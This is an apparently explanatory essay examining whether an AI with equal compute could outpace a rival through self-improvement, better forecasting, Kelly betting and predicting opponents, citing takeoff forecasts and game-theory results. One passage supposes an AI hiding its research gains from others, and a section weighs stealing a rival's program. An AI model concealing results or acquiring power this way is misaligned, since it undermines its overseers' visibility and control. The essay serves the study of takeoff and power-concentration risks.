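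Prediction could matter most here. Whitfill and Wu use x for the benefit of extrapolating from small experiments. If a developer can learn what it needs from a run a thousandth the size of its largest, x is 1,000. If better forecasts raised A's x to 2,000 while B's stayed at 1,000, A could run twice as many informative experiments on the same chips. A could also choose better experiments. If one idea in twenty works and B picks at random, B will get about five successes from a hundred tests. If A can pick well enough that one in ten of its ideas works, it will get about ten successes from the same number of tests.

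A one-off gain of this kind wouldn't remove the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed x doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To keep accelerating, A would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. But a shortage of experiments would limit B just as much, and it would increase the value of good judgement about which ones to run. The compute bottleneck is therefore a strong objection to runaway growth, but a much weaker one to A becoming, say, twice as capable as B.

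### How much developers differ at equal compute

Companies already differ in how capable a model they get from the same amount of training compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with the compute used to train it, its release date and its developer.

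The researchers estimated that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. In their statistical model, the roughly 26-fold difference between the two companies would be enough to raise a score from 50% to about 75% with no additional compute. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company, even after the researchers allowed for release dates. A model at the 90th percentile used compute about 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

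The study also found that compute accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model in the first part of the period and 88% of the performance of the best model in the last part. From this Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. But compute mattered so much partly because it varied so much. The later model used nearly 5,000 times as much as the earlier one, and no difference in software came close to that. If A and B have equal compute, the largest cause of difference between real models is gone, and any remaining gap has to come from software.

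The study doesn't justify expecting a 26-fold or 41-fold gap between A and B, though. It found its biggest efficiency differences among smaller models, and a developer might make a small model look efficient by specialising it or training it on the output of a larger one. The study calculates compute from a model's size and the amount of text used to train it, so its estimate would leave out the compute used for the larger model. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company, so one efficient model is weak evidence of lasting skill.

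Even so, the differences needn't be anywhere near that large to matter, and the study makes a threefold advantage look quite ordinary.

Developers with more compute may also benefit more from the same idea. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured progress in algorithms comes from methods that work better at larger scales. They find that developers who kept up with the largest training runs became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers gained far less. Resource parity removes this source of inequality because A and B can train models of the same size, so both can benefit fully from methods that work better on large models.

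However, the same finding could slow the feedback loop for both of them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which

capability = min(S, T) × T

where T is training compute. If T stays at 1,000, improving software from 10 to 1,000 raises capability from 10,000 to a million. Any further improvement does nothing until the developer gets more chips. Real progress probably isn't this rigid, but a loop that ran on fixed hardware could use up the improvements that suit that hardware.

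Such methods may also be hard to recognise early, because they can look unimpressive in small tests. An AI that could predict which of them would work at full scale would avoid many expensive failures, and it might be able to keep the results to itself. Like Yudkowsky, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says a company's gains might not spread, either because they are kept secret or because designs differ too much for an improvement to carry over.

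### How much research AI does now

Developers have started to publish measurements of how much of their research AI has taken over. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divided its work on AI models into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and rated how far AI has automated each one. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and as Tadepalli points out, it has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual categories.

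If AI did 26% of the research work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people must spend time checking its output.

Other measures point in the same direction but vary widely in size. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about four times, which the economists think is very likely too high. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for Anthropic's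 2025 models. Models do well on optimisation problems with clear scores but still fail many complex debugging tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues use figures like these to estimate whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. On their figures, tripling software efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. They also assume, based on past growth, that each tripling takes about three times as much research effort as the last. For the loop to keep going without more people or chips, a seven-point gain must make research about three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

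To see how close AI is to this threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume the older model gave engineers no benefit, since early studies had found no clear one, and accept the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for the newer model. That is about 9% per point, compounded, so seven points would make research only about 1.85 times as productive, well short of the threshold of three. In the simple loop, this corresponds to an r of a little under 0.6.

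This is the best available evidence that AI research wasn't yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but it is rough. If the true gain in productivity was twofold, the figure falls to about 4% per point. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the figure would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing, and say their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In July 2026, OpenAI reported one sign of a change: the share of its research compute going to internal use of coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

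Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a long run of acceleration, because AI may be much better at improving some parts of a system than others. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's potential, AI can at most double its speed. And if half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can't improve, making the other half free only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which would end when the remaining parts became the bottleneck. They also think AI might improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and more slowly at everything else. An AI that pulled ahead of B in this way would have better software, but it might be no better at running a company or predicting a rival.

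### Forecasts of how fast it could go

Davidson and Houlden estimated how fast AI would progress once it could fully automate AI research. They assumed that this automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with about a 60% chance that progress would then keep accelerating. They also assumed that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. From these assumptions, they calculated about a 60% chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth. They put the chances of the same amounts of progress within four months at about 40% and 10%.

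These figures depend on more than r because automation itself provides a large initial boost, which makes the takeoff start fast. If r were 1.07, the central estimate, later acceleration would be slow, but a 32-fold jump at the start would still bring very rapid progress for as long as software had room to improve. The compute bottleneck could limit that initial boost, since replacing human researchers with many more AIs might achieve little if experiments remained scarce.

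Forecasters asked about a nearer date were more cautious. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave it 20%, and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave it 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. The two forecasts are compatible, since AI could become able to build its successor without tripling the growth rate of effective compute.

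If ten years of progress took four months, the fastest of these speeds, a system one month behind would lack improvements that used to take about two and a half years.

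## How does better prediction turn equal capital into unequal capital?

Better software won't get A more chips unless A can turn it into money. The most direct way to make money from a good forecast is to bet on it. If A and B start with equal capital and keep betting against each other, the more accurate forecaster tends to end up with most of the money, and a fairly simple calculation shows how long that takes.

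### How much to stake

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets baseball results over a private wire while others still offer even-money bets. If the wire is always right, the gambler should stake everything on every game and will double the money each time. If the wire is right only 60% of the time, staking everything still gives the highest average winnings, but that average comes from a tiny chance of a huge fortune. The chance that the gambler has any money left after ten games is about 0.6%.

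Kelly therefore looked for the stake that makes capital compound fastest over a long series of bets. At even money, that stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 20% of the gambler's current capital. The capital then typically grows by about 2% per game. If the games never stop, this gambler will almost certainly overtake anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. The growth depends on reinvesting the winnings. A gambler who could stake only one dollar a week would still be making an average of about 20 cents a week years later.

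Kelly betting means dividing all your capital among the possible outcomes in proportion to how likely you think each one is, whatever the odds or the number of outcomes. Bets on opposite outcomes cancel, so you risk money only if your probabilities differ from those implied by the prices. Suppose a contract paying $1 if it rains costs 60 cents, and a contract paying $1 if it stays dry costs 40 cents. Somebody with $100 who thinks the chance of rain is 60% will spend $60 on rain and $40 on dry weather, and will get $100 back either way.

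### Why the more accurate forecaster gets richer

Suppose A and B have $50 each and bet on an event with a true probability of 0.6. A believes the probability is 0.6 and B believes it is 0.5, so A puts $30 on the event happening and $20 on it not happening, while B puts $25 on each. Of the $100 in the pot, $55 is on the event happening. If it happens, A gets 30/55 of the pot, or $54.55, and B gets $45.45. If it doesn't, A gets 20/45 of the pot, or $44.44, and B gets $55.56. The ratio of A's wealth to B's goes from 1 to either 1.2 or 0.8.

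These two numbers are simply A's probability for what happened divided by B's: 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5. The price doesn't affect them because both AIs pay the same price. Over many bets the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and the average change in the logarithm per bet is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

This is also the relative entropy of B's forecast, a measure of how far a forecast is from the truth. To calculate it, divide the true probability of each outcome by the forecast probability, take the logarithm, and average the results, weighting each outcome by its true probability. If q is the true probability of outcome s and b is the forecast probability, then

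I(b) = Σ q(s) × ln(q(s)/b(s))

Relative entropy is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise.

A doesn't have to be exactly right to win. If A's forecast is a, the wealth ratio changes by a factor of a(s)/b(s) whenever outcome s occurs, so

average growth of ln(A's wealth / B's wealth) = Σ q(s) × ln(a(s)/b(s)) = I(b) − I(a)

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) derives this result for markets with any number of traders. A gains on B whenever A's forecasts are closer to the truth.

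At 0.020 per bet, the ratio typically doubles in about 34 bets and reaches 100 to 1 in about 230. Luck can outweigh skill for a while, so B still has about a 25% chance of being ahead after 34 bets and about a 6% chance after 230.

If B believes 0.59 instead of 0.5, its relative entropy is about 0.0002, and the ratio takes about 3,350 bets to double. Making B's error ten times smaller slows the divergence between the two AIs by a factor of about a hundred, because relative entropy is roughly proportional to the square of the error. Easley and colleagues find the same relationship when they calculate how long a slightly inaccurate trader can keep a large share of the market against an accurate one.

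A one-point advantage is worth more when both forecasts are poor. If A estimates a probability of 0.55 and B estimates 0.54, doubling takes about 310 bets, even though the gap is the same as between 0.6 and 0.59.

A also gains much faster if it can tell apart events that look the same to B. If the two AIs bet on the hundred shipments from the earlier example one at a time, A's wealth relative to B's would double about every three shipments.

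### Markets that reward accuracy

Traders in a real economy also spend some of their money. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that wealth still moves to the traders with more accurate beliefs if markets are complete, meaning people can bet on every outcome that matters to them, and everyone is equally patient, meaning they put the same value on future spending relative to spending now.

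Better prediction can make equal capital unequal even if nobody learns anything. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) simulated a market with 100 traders, each with a fixed belief about the probability of a repeated event. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest traders were those who believed its probability was about two thirds. The market price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so it had moved towards the observed frequency. Each trader's share of the wealth changes exactly as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, would update the probability that the trader is right.

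### From bets to days

A pulls ahead sooner if it can settle more bets per day. The table shows the typical time for A's wealth to reach 2 or 100 times B's when A correctly puts the probability at 0.6.

| Bets settled per day | 2 to 1, if B believes 0.5 | 100 to 1, if B believes 0.5 | 2 to 1, if B believes 0.59 | 100 to 1, if B believes 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 weeks | 8 months | 9 years | 61 years |
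| 100 | 8 hours | 2 days | 5 weeks | 7 months |
| 10,000 | 5 minutes | 33 minutes | 8 hours | 2 days |

For A's advantage in prediction to compound, its bets have to be independent, and A has to collect its winnings from one before staking them on the next. Ten thousand bets on the path of the same hurricane give A little more advantage than a single bet. A faster AI can place its bets sooner, but it still has to wait for the outcome. Financial prices change many times a second, whereas a bet on whether a new drug will work takes years to settle.

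Takeoff speed matters because it affects the gap in accuracy between the two forecasters. In a gradual takeoff, with B only slightly less accurate than A, betting would take a long time to make A much richer than B. If an abrupt improvement made the accuracy gap ten times as large, money could move from B to A a hundred times as fast.

The times in the table hold only if B keeps making the same error. If both AIs eventually learn the right probabilities, A gains only while B is catching up. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) compares traders who start with different numbers of unknown quantities to estimate. According to its formula, if B has one more unknown to estimate than A, the ratio of A's wealth to B's grows roughly with the square root of the number of bets, so a hundred times as many bets would make it only about ten times as large.

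Learning quickly can also be worth more than getting the right answer eventually. Easley and colleagues simulated a market in which the true probability was 0.7. One trader quickly settled on 0.8, the best of the three possibilities it considered, while its rival learned more slowly but could find the true probability. The slower trader held almost all the wealth in the second half of the million-round simulation. But in the first 10,000 rounds, the faster one held half the wealth about half the time. At a hundred bets a day, those 10,000 rounds would take more than three months, which could be longer than a fast takeoff.

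### The limit on A's winnings

If A and B start with $50 each and bet only against each other, A can win no more than B's $50, so even a very high wealth ratio means A has at most doubled its capital. A owns $66.67 of the $100 when the ratio is 2 to 1, $99.01 when it is 100 to 1, and $99.99 when it is 10,000 to 1. Almost all the later growth in the ratio comes from B's share shrinking towards zero.

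Against nine equal rivals, A could multiply its capital by up to ten. If A and B also bet against the public, A could win much more. The ratio of A's capital to B's would grow at the same average rate, since they would still pay the same prices, but both could get richer for a time at the public's expense. To gain power over the world this way, A would need the rest of the world to keep betting against it.

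### When the better forecaster doesn't win

B's simplest defence is to stop betting, but it can also bet less. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking half the Kelly amount is equivalent to Kelly betting on a belief halfway between one's own and the market price. If B did this in the 0.6 against 0.5 example, the price would start at about 0.57, so B would bet as if it believed the probability were 0.53. The log of the wealth ratio would at first grow by about 0.009 per bet instead of 0.020. As A grew richer, the price would move towards 0.6, and growth would slow to about 0.005 per bet.

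If B trusted the price completely, it wouldn't bet at all. In theory, rational traders should refuse to bet against each other, because the other side's willingness to trade suggests that it knows something. In practice people do trade, and some of them must be wrong about having an advantage. But an AI that knew it was facing a better forecaster would have good reason to stay out, and it could read A's opinion from the price without betting. Blume and Easley suggest in *The Market Organism* (2006) that prediction markets on elections may be accurate at least as much because traders learn from prices as because money moves to the best forecasters.

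A trader who saves more can outlast one who forecasts better. Blume and Easley calculate a survival index for each trader, ln β − I, where β measures patience and I is relative entropy. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's eventually loses almost everything. In their simplest model, β is also the share of its wealth that the trader reinvests each round. If A reinvests 95%, B can make up for believing the probability is 0.5 by reinvesting about 97%. If B believes it is 0.59, reinvesting 95.02% is enough. A's owners could easily cancel out a small forecasting advantage by taking slightly more of its profits as dividends.

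Accuracy can even be a handicap in incomplete markets. Blume and Easley describe two people buying the same asset. One correctly expects their money to double, and the other expects it to triple. No available contract lets them bet on who is right. The optimist saves more because they expect a higher return, and so gets richer. The accurate buyer's share of the pair's wealth falls from a half to less than 2% in ten rounds. A and B would face similar gaps, since no exchange sells contracts on whether an unpublished research idea will work or what B will do next.

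A also moves prices by trading. The calculation assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which is reasonable for one small investor among thousands but not when A owns half the money. In the $50 example, A's own bet raised the price from 0.50 to 0.55, halving the gap between the price and the true value of 0.60. A could bet less to keep the price low, but then it would also win less. Fees can wipe out a small advantage. If a contract worth 60 cents costs 59 cents plus a 2-cent fee, the buyer loses a cent on average.

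Other conditions are harder to satisfy during a takeoff. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) find in *Market Selection* that accurate traders reliably win if either total wealth or risk aversion stays within fixed limits, but that the result doesn't extend much further. In a rapidly growing economy, an inaccurate trader who is more willing to postpone spending may win. As the Oxford economist Norman points out, the standard result also takes the economy's path as given, whereas powerful AIs would change the economy they were betting on.

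Finally, the better forecaster needs enough time to build up wealth. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models a population in which newcomers replace people who die. Accurate forecasters tend to die before their accuracy has made them rich, and the wealthy are often people whose beliefs used to be right. AI developers replace their models every few months but keep the capital, so turnover is less of an obstacle for A as long as each new version forecasts at least as well as the last.

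### Choosing projects instead of bets

Most companies invest in projects, such as new products or research, rather than bets. Kelly thought his theory might apply to other investments if people could reinvest their profits and choose how much to put into each one.

Suppose A and B each have $100 million and spend all their capital each year on a hundred equally expensive projects. A successful project returns twice its cost, and a failed one returns nothing. If 60% of A's projects succeed and 55% of B's do, A has $120 million after the first year and B has $110 million. If both reinvest everything in larger projects with the same returns, after ten years A will have about $620 million and B about $260 million. A's money comes from customers and not from B, so both can get richer.

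The gap grows much more slowly if there is room for only a hundred projects of the original size each year. A then makes $20 million a year and B makes $10 million, so after ten years they have $300 million and $200 million. Their wealth ratio is 1.5 instead of 2.4, and it will never exceed 2. Easley and colleagues similarly note that less skilled competitors can keep earning money if their profits don't compound. A's advantage in choosing projects therefore compounds only as long as it can find more good ones to fund.

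The share of earnings each company pays out can also matter more than how well it chooses. Blume and Easley describe work by the economists Dutta and Radner on firms that try to pay their shareholders as much as possible over time. These firms almost certainly fail eventually, because they pay out money that could have carried them through bad years. Firms that keep more in reserve have a chance of surviving indefinitely.

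In a market, B could protect itself from A by refusing to bet, but that doesn't protect it against A's better projects. B can, however, watch which projects A funds and copy them.

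## How much computing does it take to predict a rival?

A's forecasts would be more useful if they also covered B. A could then bid slightly more than B at every auction, or launch each product a week before B's version. But that gives B a reason to be unpredictable, and game theorists have worked out how large an advantage A would need to predict B anyway.

Researchers often study a simple game called odds and evens, or matching pennies. In each round, A and B choose 0 or 1 at the same time. A wins a point from B if their choices match and loses a point to B if they differ. A therefore does well by predicting B, and B does well by being hard to predict.

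If B flips a fair coin every round, no amount of computing gives A an advantage, because every choice A makes has a 50% chance of matching. *Game Derandomization* (Epstein, 2024) uses the fact that a coin-flipper's score typically strays from zero by about the square root of the number of rounds. After a million rounds, A has about one chance in six of being at least 1,000 points ahead by luck, but a 1,000-point lead is only a thousandth of a point per round.

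### How random B has to be

If B instead chooses 1 in 60% of rounds, A can choose 1 every time and win an average of 0.2 points per round. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) proves a more general result. It measures randomness in bits, where a fair coin flip provides one bit. If B's randomness falls short of one bit per round by a fraction ε, A can win at least ε points per round. For example, if B flips a coin in nine rounds out of ten and follows a fixed pattern in the tenth, A can win at least 0.1 points per round on average. A can sometimes win much more than this minimum. B's 60% habit reduces its randomness by only 0.03 bits per round but lets A win 0.2 points.

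To be sure of these winnings, A must know B's strategy and have unlimited computing power. If A's computing power is limited, B can use a short secret random number, called a seed, to generate a long sequence that looks random. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) recognised in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that this protects B if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Modern encryption depends on the same assumption, which nobody has proved. Hubáček and colleagues show that if this assumption is false, an efficient predictor can gain some advantage over any player whose supply of true randomness doesn't keep pace with the number of rounds.

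B therefore needs very few resources to defend itself. A secret seed of a few hundred bits would probably protect it for as long as the two AIs play, unless A steals the seed or breaks the method B uses to stretch it into a longer sequence.

### Machines with limited memory

B might not randomise in every round, and A could then try to predict it. Game theorists often study how well this works by modelling both players as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the rival's move determines which state comes next. A machine with one state can only repeat the same move. With two states, it can alternate between 0 and 1 or copy its rival's last move. Each state is one complete configuration of the machine's memory, so ten bits of memory allow 1,024 states.

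Neyman (2006), in *Recent developments in learning and competition with finite automata*, asks how much smarter one player must be to predict another well enough to choose the best reply in most rounds, whatever the payoffs. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, had already shown that being moderately smarter isn't enough. If player B has n states and player A has n², or any other fixed power of n, A's average winnings shrink to zero as n grows.

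B can defend itself by flipping a coin n times before the game and building a machine that repeats the resulting sequence forever. If n is 1,000, A's million states give it only about 20 bits of memory, far too few to record a sequence of 1,000 moves. A's machine is also unlikely to match B's sequence by luck. Starting from any particular state, it has about one chance in seven billion of matching at least 600 of the 1,000 moves, so the chance that any of its million states would do so is at most about 1 in 7,000. If n is 10,000 and A has n² states, the chance that any of them would match at least 60% of the moves is less than 1 in 10⁷⁹.

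Squaring a machine's number of states only doubles its memory in bits, and raising that number to the tenth power multiplies the bits by ten. So even ten times B's memory wouldn't give A a lasting advantage if B's machine were large enough. Ben-Porath also shows that A can win if it has exponentially more states than B.

*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) works out how many more states A needs. In odds and evens, A does almost as well with about 2ⁿ states as it would if it saw B's moves in advance. In games with more options, the 2 becomes the number of moves available to whichever player has fewer. When n is large, 1.999ⁿ states are already enough to win nearly every round, so A's performance doesn't jump at 2ⁿ. The paper leaves open how well A could do with far fewer states, such as 1.5ⁿ.

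### Beating every possible machine

A harder task for A is to win all but a finite number of rounds against every machine with n states. Makarov (2020) proves in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* that A needs roughly 2ⁿ states to do this, which is about a thousand if n is 10 and about 10³⁰ if n is 100.

To see why, suppose B repeats a sequence of ten moves. To keep winning, A must eventually repeat the same sequence, so it needs a loop of at least ten states. There are 99 such sequences, if we ignore where each one starts and leave out those that repeat a shorter one. A needs a separate loop for each, which takes at least 990 states.

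Makarov also shows that 2ⁿ states times a fixed power of n are enough. His machine guesses how B behaves, plays accordingly, and switches to another guess whenever it loses a round. Each guess needs to cover only how B behaves while losing, because B will never win again if the guess is right. For n = 100, this leaves fewer than 10³³ patterns of behaviour to consider, compared with about 10⁴³² complete machines. His machine contains many copies of each pattern, so it has roughly 10⁴⁰ states. Ben-Porath's earlier method, which tests complete machines, would need about 10⁴³⁴ states.

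The theorem doesn't imply that A would need 10³⁰ chips. A machine with 10⁴⁰ states needs only about 134 bits of memory to keep track of its current state. The count also favours B, because B's sequence is part of its design and takes up no memory, whereas A has to discover and remember it.

A would instead need a lot of time or a lot of calculation. If it tested its guesses one by one, it would lose a round for every wrong guess, and working through 10³⁰ guesses at a billion rounds a second would take more than 30 trillion years. A could lose far fewer rounds by starting with all 10⁴³² possible machines and predicting the move that most of the remaining ones would make. Every mistake would then rule out at least half of the remaining machines, so A would make no more than about 1,435 mistakes. But it would have to compute the next move of every remaining machine, starting with all 10⁴³².

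A can use shortcuts to predict a simple rival. If A knows that B is repeating a sequence of 100 moves, it can record the sequence once and play it back. But if B uses a good cipher to choose its moves, there should be no practical shortcut.

### When A knows B's program

A can skip this search if it has B's program. It can run a copy, see what the copy is about to do, and make the same move. This takes no more states than B has.

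If A has the program but doesn't know which state B is in, Makarov shows that n² states are enough. A first assumes that B started in the first of its possible states. Each time A loses a round, it switches to the next starting state that could still be right and works out which state B would be in by now. Against a machine with 100 states, A loses at most 99 rounds before it wins every round. Based on tests with machines of up to four states, Makarov suspects that far fewer than n² may be enough.

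| What A knows about B | States A needs if B has 10 | States A needs if B has 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Its program and current state | at most 10 | at most 100 |
| Its program only | at most 100 | at most 10,000 |
| Only how many states it has | at least about 1,000 | at least about 10³⁰ |

Information about a rival can therefore replace a vast amount of computing. If A and B have the same chips, stealing B's software would help A predict B far more than any plausible improvement in A's own software. But if B decides by flipping a real coin, A could learn from the software only that B will flip it, not how it will land.

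Running a copy of a large AI also takes a lot of computing. If B used its entire data centre to make a decision, A would need all of its own to reproduce that decision in the same time, with no capacity left for other work. A would also need the private data and instructions that B was using. A stolen copy would be most useful for predicting small, routine decisions, and would become less accurate as B's owners updated the original.

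### Two good predictors

If A and B try to predict each other, prediction can become harder for both. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes two people playing matching pennies for snacks and drinks, with neither knowing how much the other likes each prize. For ten rounds B has alternated between tails and heads, so A expects tails next and decides to play tails. If B is also a good predictor, it expects this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong.

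Both players could predict correctly if at least one of them randomised and the other knew the odds. But a player who only wants the best expected prize has no reason to randomise unless both moves are equally good. If B thinks A has a 12.7% chance of playing heads, B has a reason to randomise only if the values it places on the four possible prizes make its two moves exactly equal at that probability. If those values can fall anywhere in a continuous range, the probability of an exact tie is zero. Foster and Young prove that in games like this at least one player almost certainly never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method the players use and however far ahead they plan.

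The theorem applies to players who learn only from each other's moves, so it doesn't cover a player that has stolen its rival's program. It also doesn't rule out that A predicts B well while B keeps misjudging A. But if B noticed that it was losing, it could limit its losses at any time by choosing its moves with a coin flip.

### Real rivals and other games

People often fail to take this precaution because they are bad at behaving randomly. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) describes an AI that plays against people by modelling how each person chooses. If B's human owners make its important decisions, A might be able to predict the owners even if it can't predict B.

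An AI can avoid many of these habits by using a random number generator, or unlearn them through practice. In *Competing neural networks*, two very simple neural networks play matching pennies, each learning to predict the other. Their moves become almost random, even though they follow fixed rules. A smarter opponent could exploit the patterns that remain, but these are small and shrink as the networks' memory gets longer. This suggests A would struggle to keep exploiting a rival that learned from its losses, though a two-move game is weak evidence about AIs running companies.

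Unpredictability can be expensive when some options are better than others. Suppose B can send a shipment by a fast route, making it worth $10 million, or by a slow route, making it worth $4 million, and A can block one of them. If A can predict the choice, B gets nothing. If B chooses at random, with a two in seven chance of taking the fast route, it makes about $2.9 million on average whichever route A blocks. That is still much less than the $10 million it would make if A left it alone.

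Most dealings between companies or countries aren't zero-sum, so A may have little reason to outguess B. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, consider a repeated version in which only one player loses points for using memory. In a long enough game, that player can do well by copying its rival's previous move, which takes less memory than keeping track of the round number. Its rival's best response is to cooperate until the last round and then betray. If mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points a round, and betraying a cooperator earns 4 and leaves the victim with nothing, then after 100 rounds the rival has 301 points and the player who copies has 297, before the deduction for memory.

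A could still use better prediction to get a better deal. Neyman and Spencer show that when A has exponentially more states than B, the worst long-run agreement A has to accept improves, while B may have to accept a worse one than before. In the shipping example, B would pay up to about $7.1 million per shipment to be left alone if A couldn't predict its route, and up to $10 million if A could.

These theorems don't limit how well A can predict customers, prices or the results of experiments. That depends on how predictable the wider world is. B can hide which project it will fund by flipping a coin, but this won't help it choose a better project. If A is better at choosing projects, it will keep that advantage even if it never predicts B's moves.

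## How far ahead can a superior forecaster see?

Customers, suppliers and the weather can be hard to predict far ahead, even though they don't try to outwit A. Many systems are chaotic, meaning that a tiny error in what the forecaster knows today grows into a large error later.

### How errors grow

Suppose an error doubles in every period of length d. If a forecaster's first measurement is wrong by an amount e, then after a time t its forecast is wrong by

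error = e × 2^(t/d)

The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some larger amount E. Solving for the time gives the horizon, the furthest ahead that the forecaster can usefully see:

horizon = d × log₂(E/e)

The forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so even a much better measurement extends it only a little. Halving the initial error adds one doubling time. A measurement a thousand times as accurate adds about ten, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and one a million times as accurate adds about twenty. If errors double every two days, a thousandfold improvement lets the forecaster see about 20 days further.

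The same formula limits A's lead over B. If errors double every week and A starts with a tenth of B's error, A can forecast about 3.3 weeks further ahead than B, whether B's horizon is two weeks or six months.

Contrary to this formula, better instruments can extend a weather forecast only so far, because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. An error about a single thundercloud can double within hours, while an error about a whole storm system takes days. Measuring finer detail therefore gains less and less time. If the first improvement adds a day to the horizon and each later one adds 60% as much as the one before, all of them together can never add more than two and a half days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a limit of this kind in 1969. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts it at about 15 days.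 Beyond that, a superior forecaster can still predict that July will be warmer than January, but has no advantage over anyone else in doing so.

Extra computing runs into a similar problem. Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that making a model less uncertain takes exponentially more computation. With the same chips as B, A couldn't forecast much further ahead through brute-force computation.

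The horizon also depends on the system being forecast. Small errors in measuring the planets' orbits take millions of years to become large, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. A would have little advantage there, because B could make the same prediction.

### The case against long-range strategy

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman used this kind of unpredictability to argue that no AI would come to dominate through superior strategy. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. Running a company for ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident that the strategy is good until the company has followed it.

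Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at engineering, hacking and at least parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that somebody will build an AI that pursues long-term goals. But its opponents would have AI too, so Barak and Edelman think the right comparison is between an AI that makes its own long-term plans and people who set the strategy themselves and use short-term AI for much of the other work. They imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. The all-AI company would win easily only if superhuman intelligence helped greatly in choosing a strategy.

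Barak and Edelman doubt that better forecasting would give an AI a decisive advantage, because the returns to intelligence shrink as the horizon gets longer. The psychologist Philip Tetlock advises forecasters to focus on questions of moderate difficulty, since simple rules are good enough for the easiest questions and even the most sophisticated model does no better than guessing on the hardest. Barak and Edelman think decade-long strategy mostly falls among the hardest questions.

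Their other arguments concern how people would use and train such an AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and a human executive could understand the reasoning and check the results. An AI chief executive might propose a plan that resembles a queen sacrifice in chess, justified only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. A sensible board would be unlikely to follow it blindly. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, so people could adopt many of an AI's good ideas without handing over control.

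Training is harder over long horizons because the AI finds out only at the end whether it succeeded. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, about 35% of ten-step attempts will avoid dead ends, but only about one in 38,000 hundred-step attempts will. This argument has weakened since 2022 because AI can now complete much longer tasks, according to METR's measurements.

Barak and Edelman also offer evidence about human leaders from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, who used the cognitive tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army.

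| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
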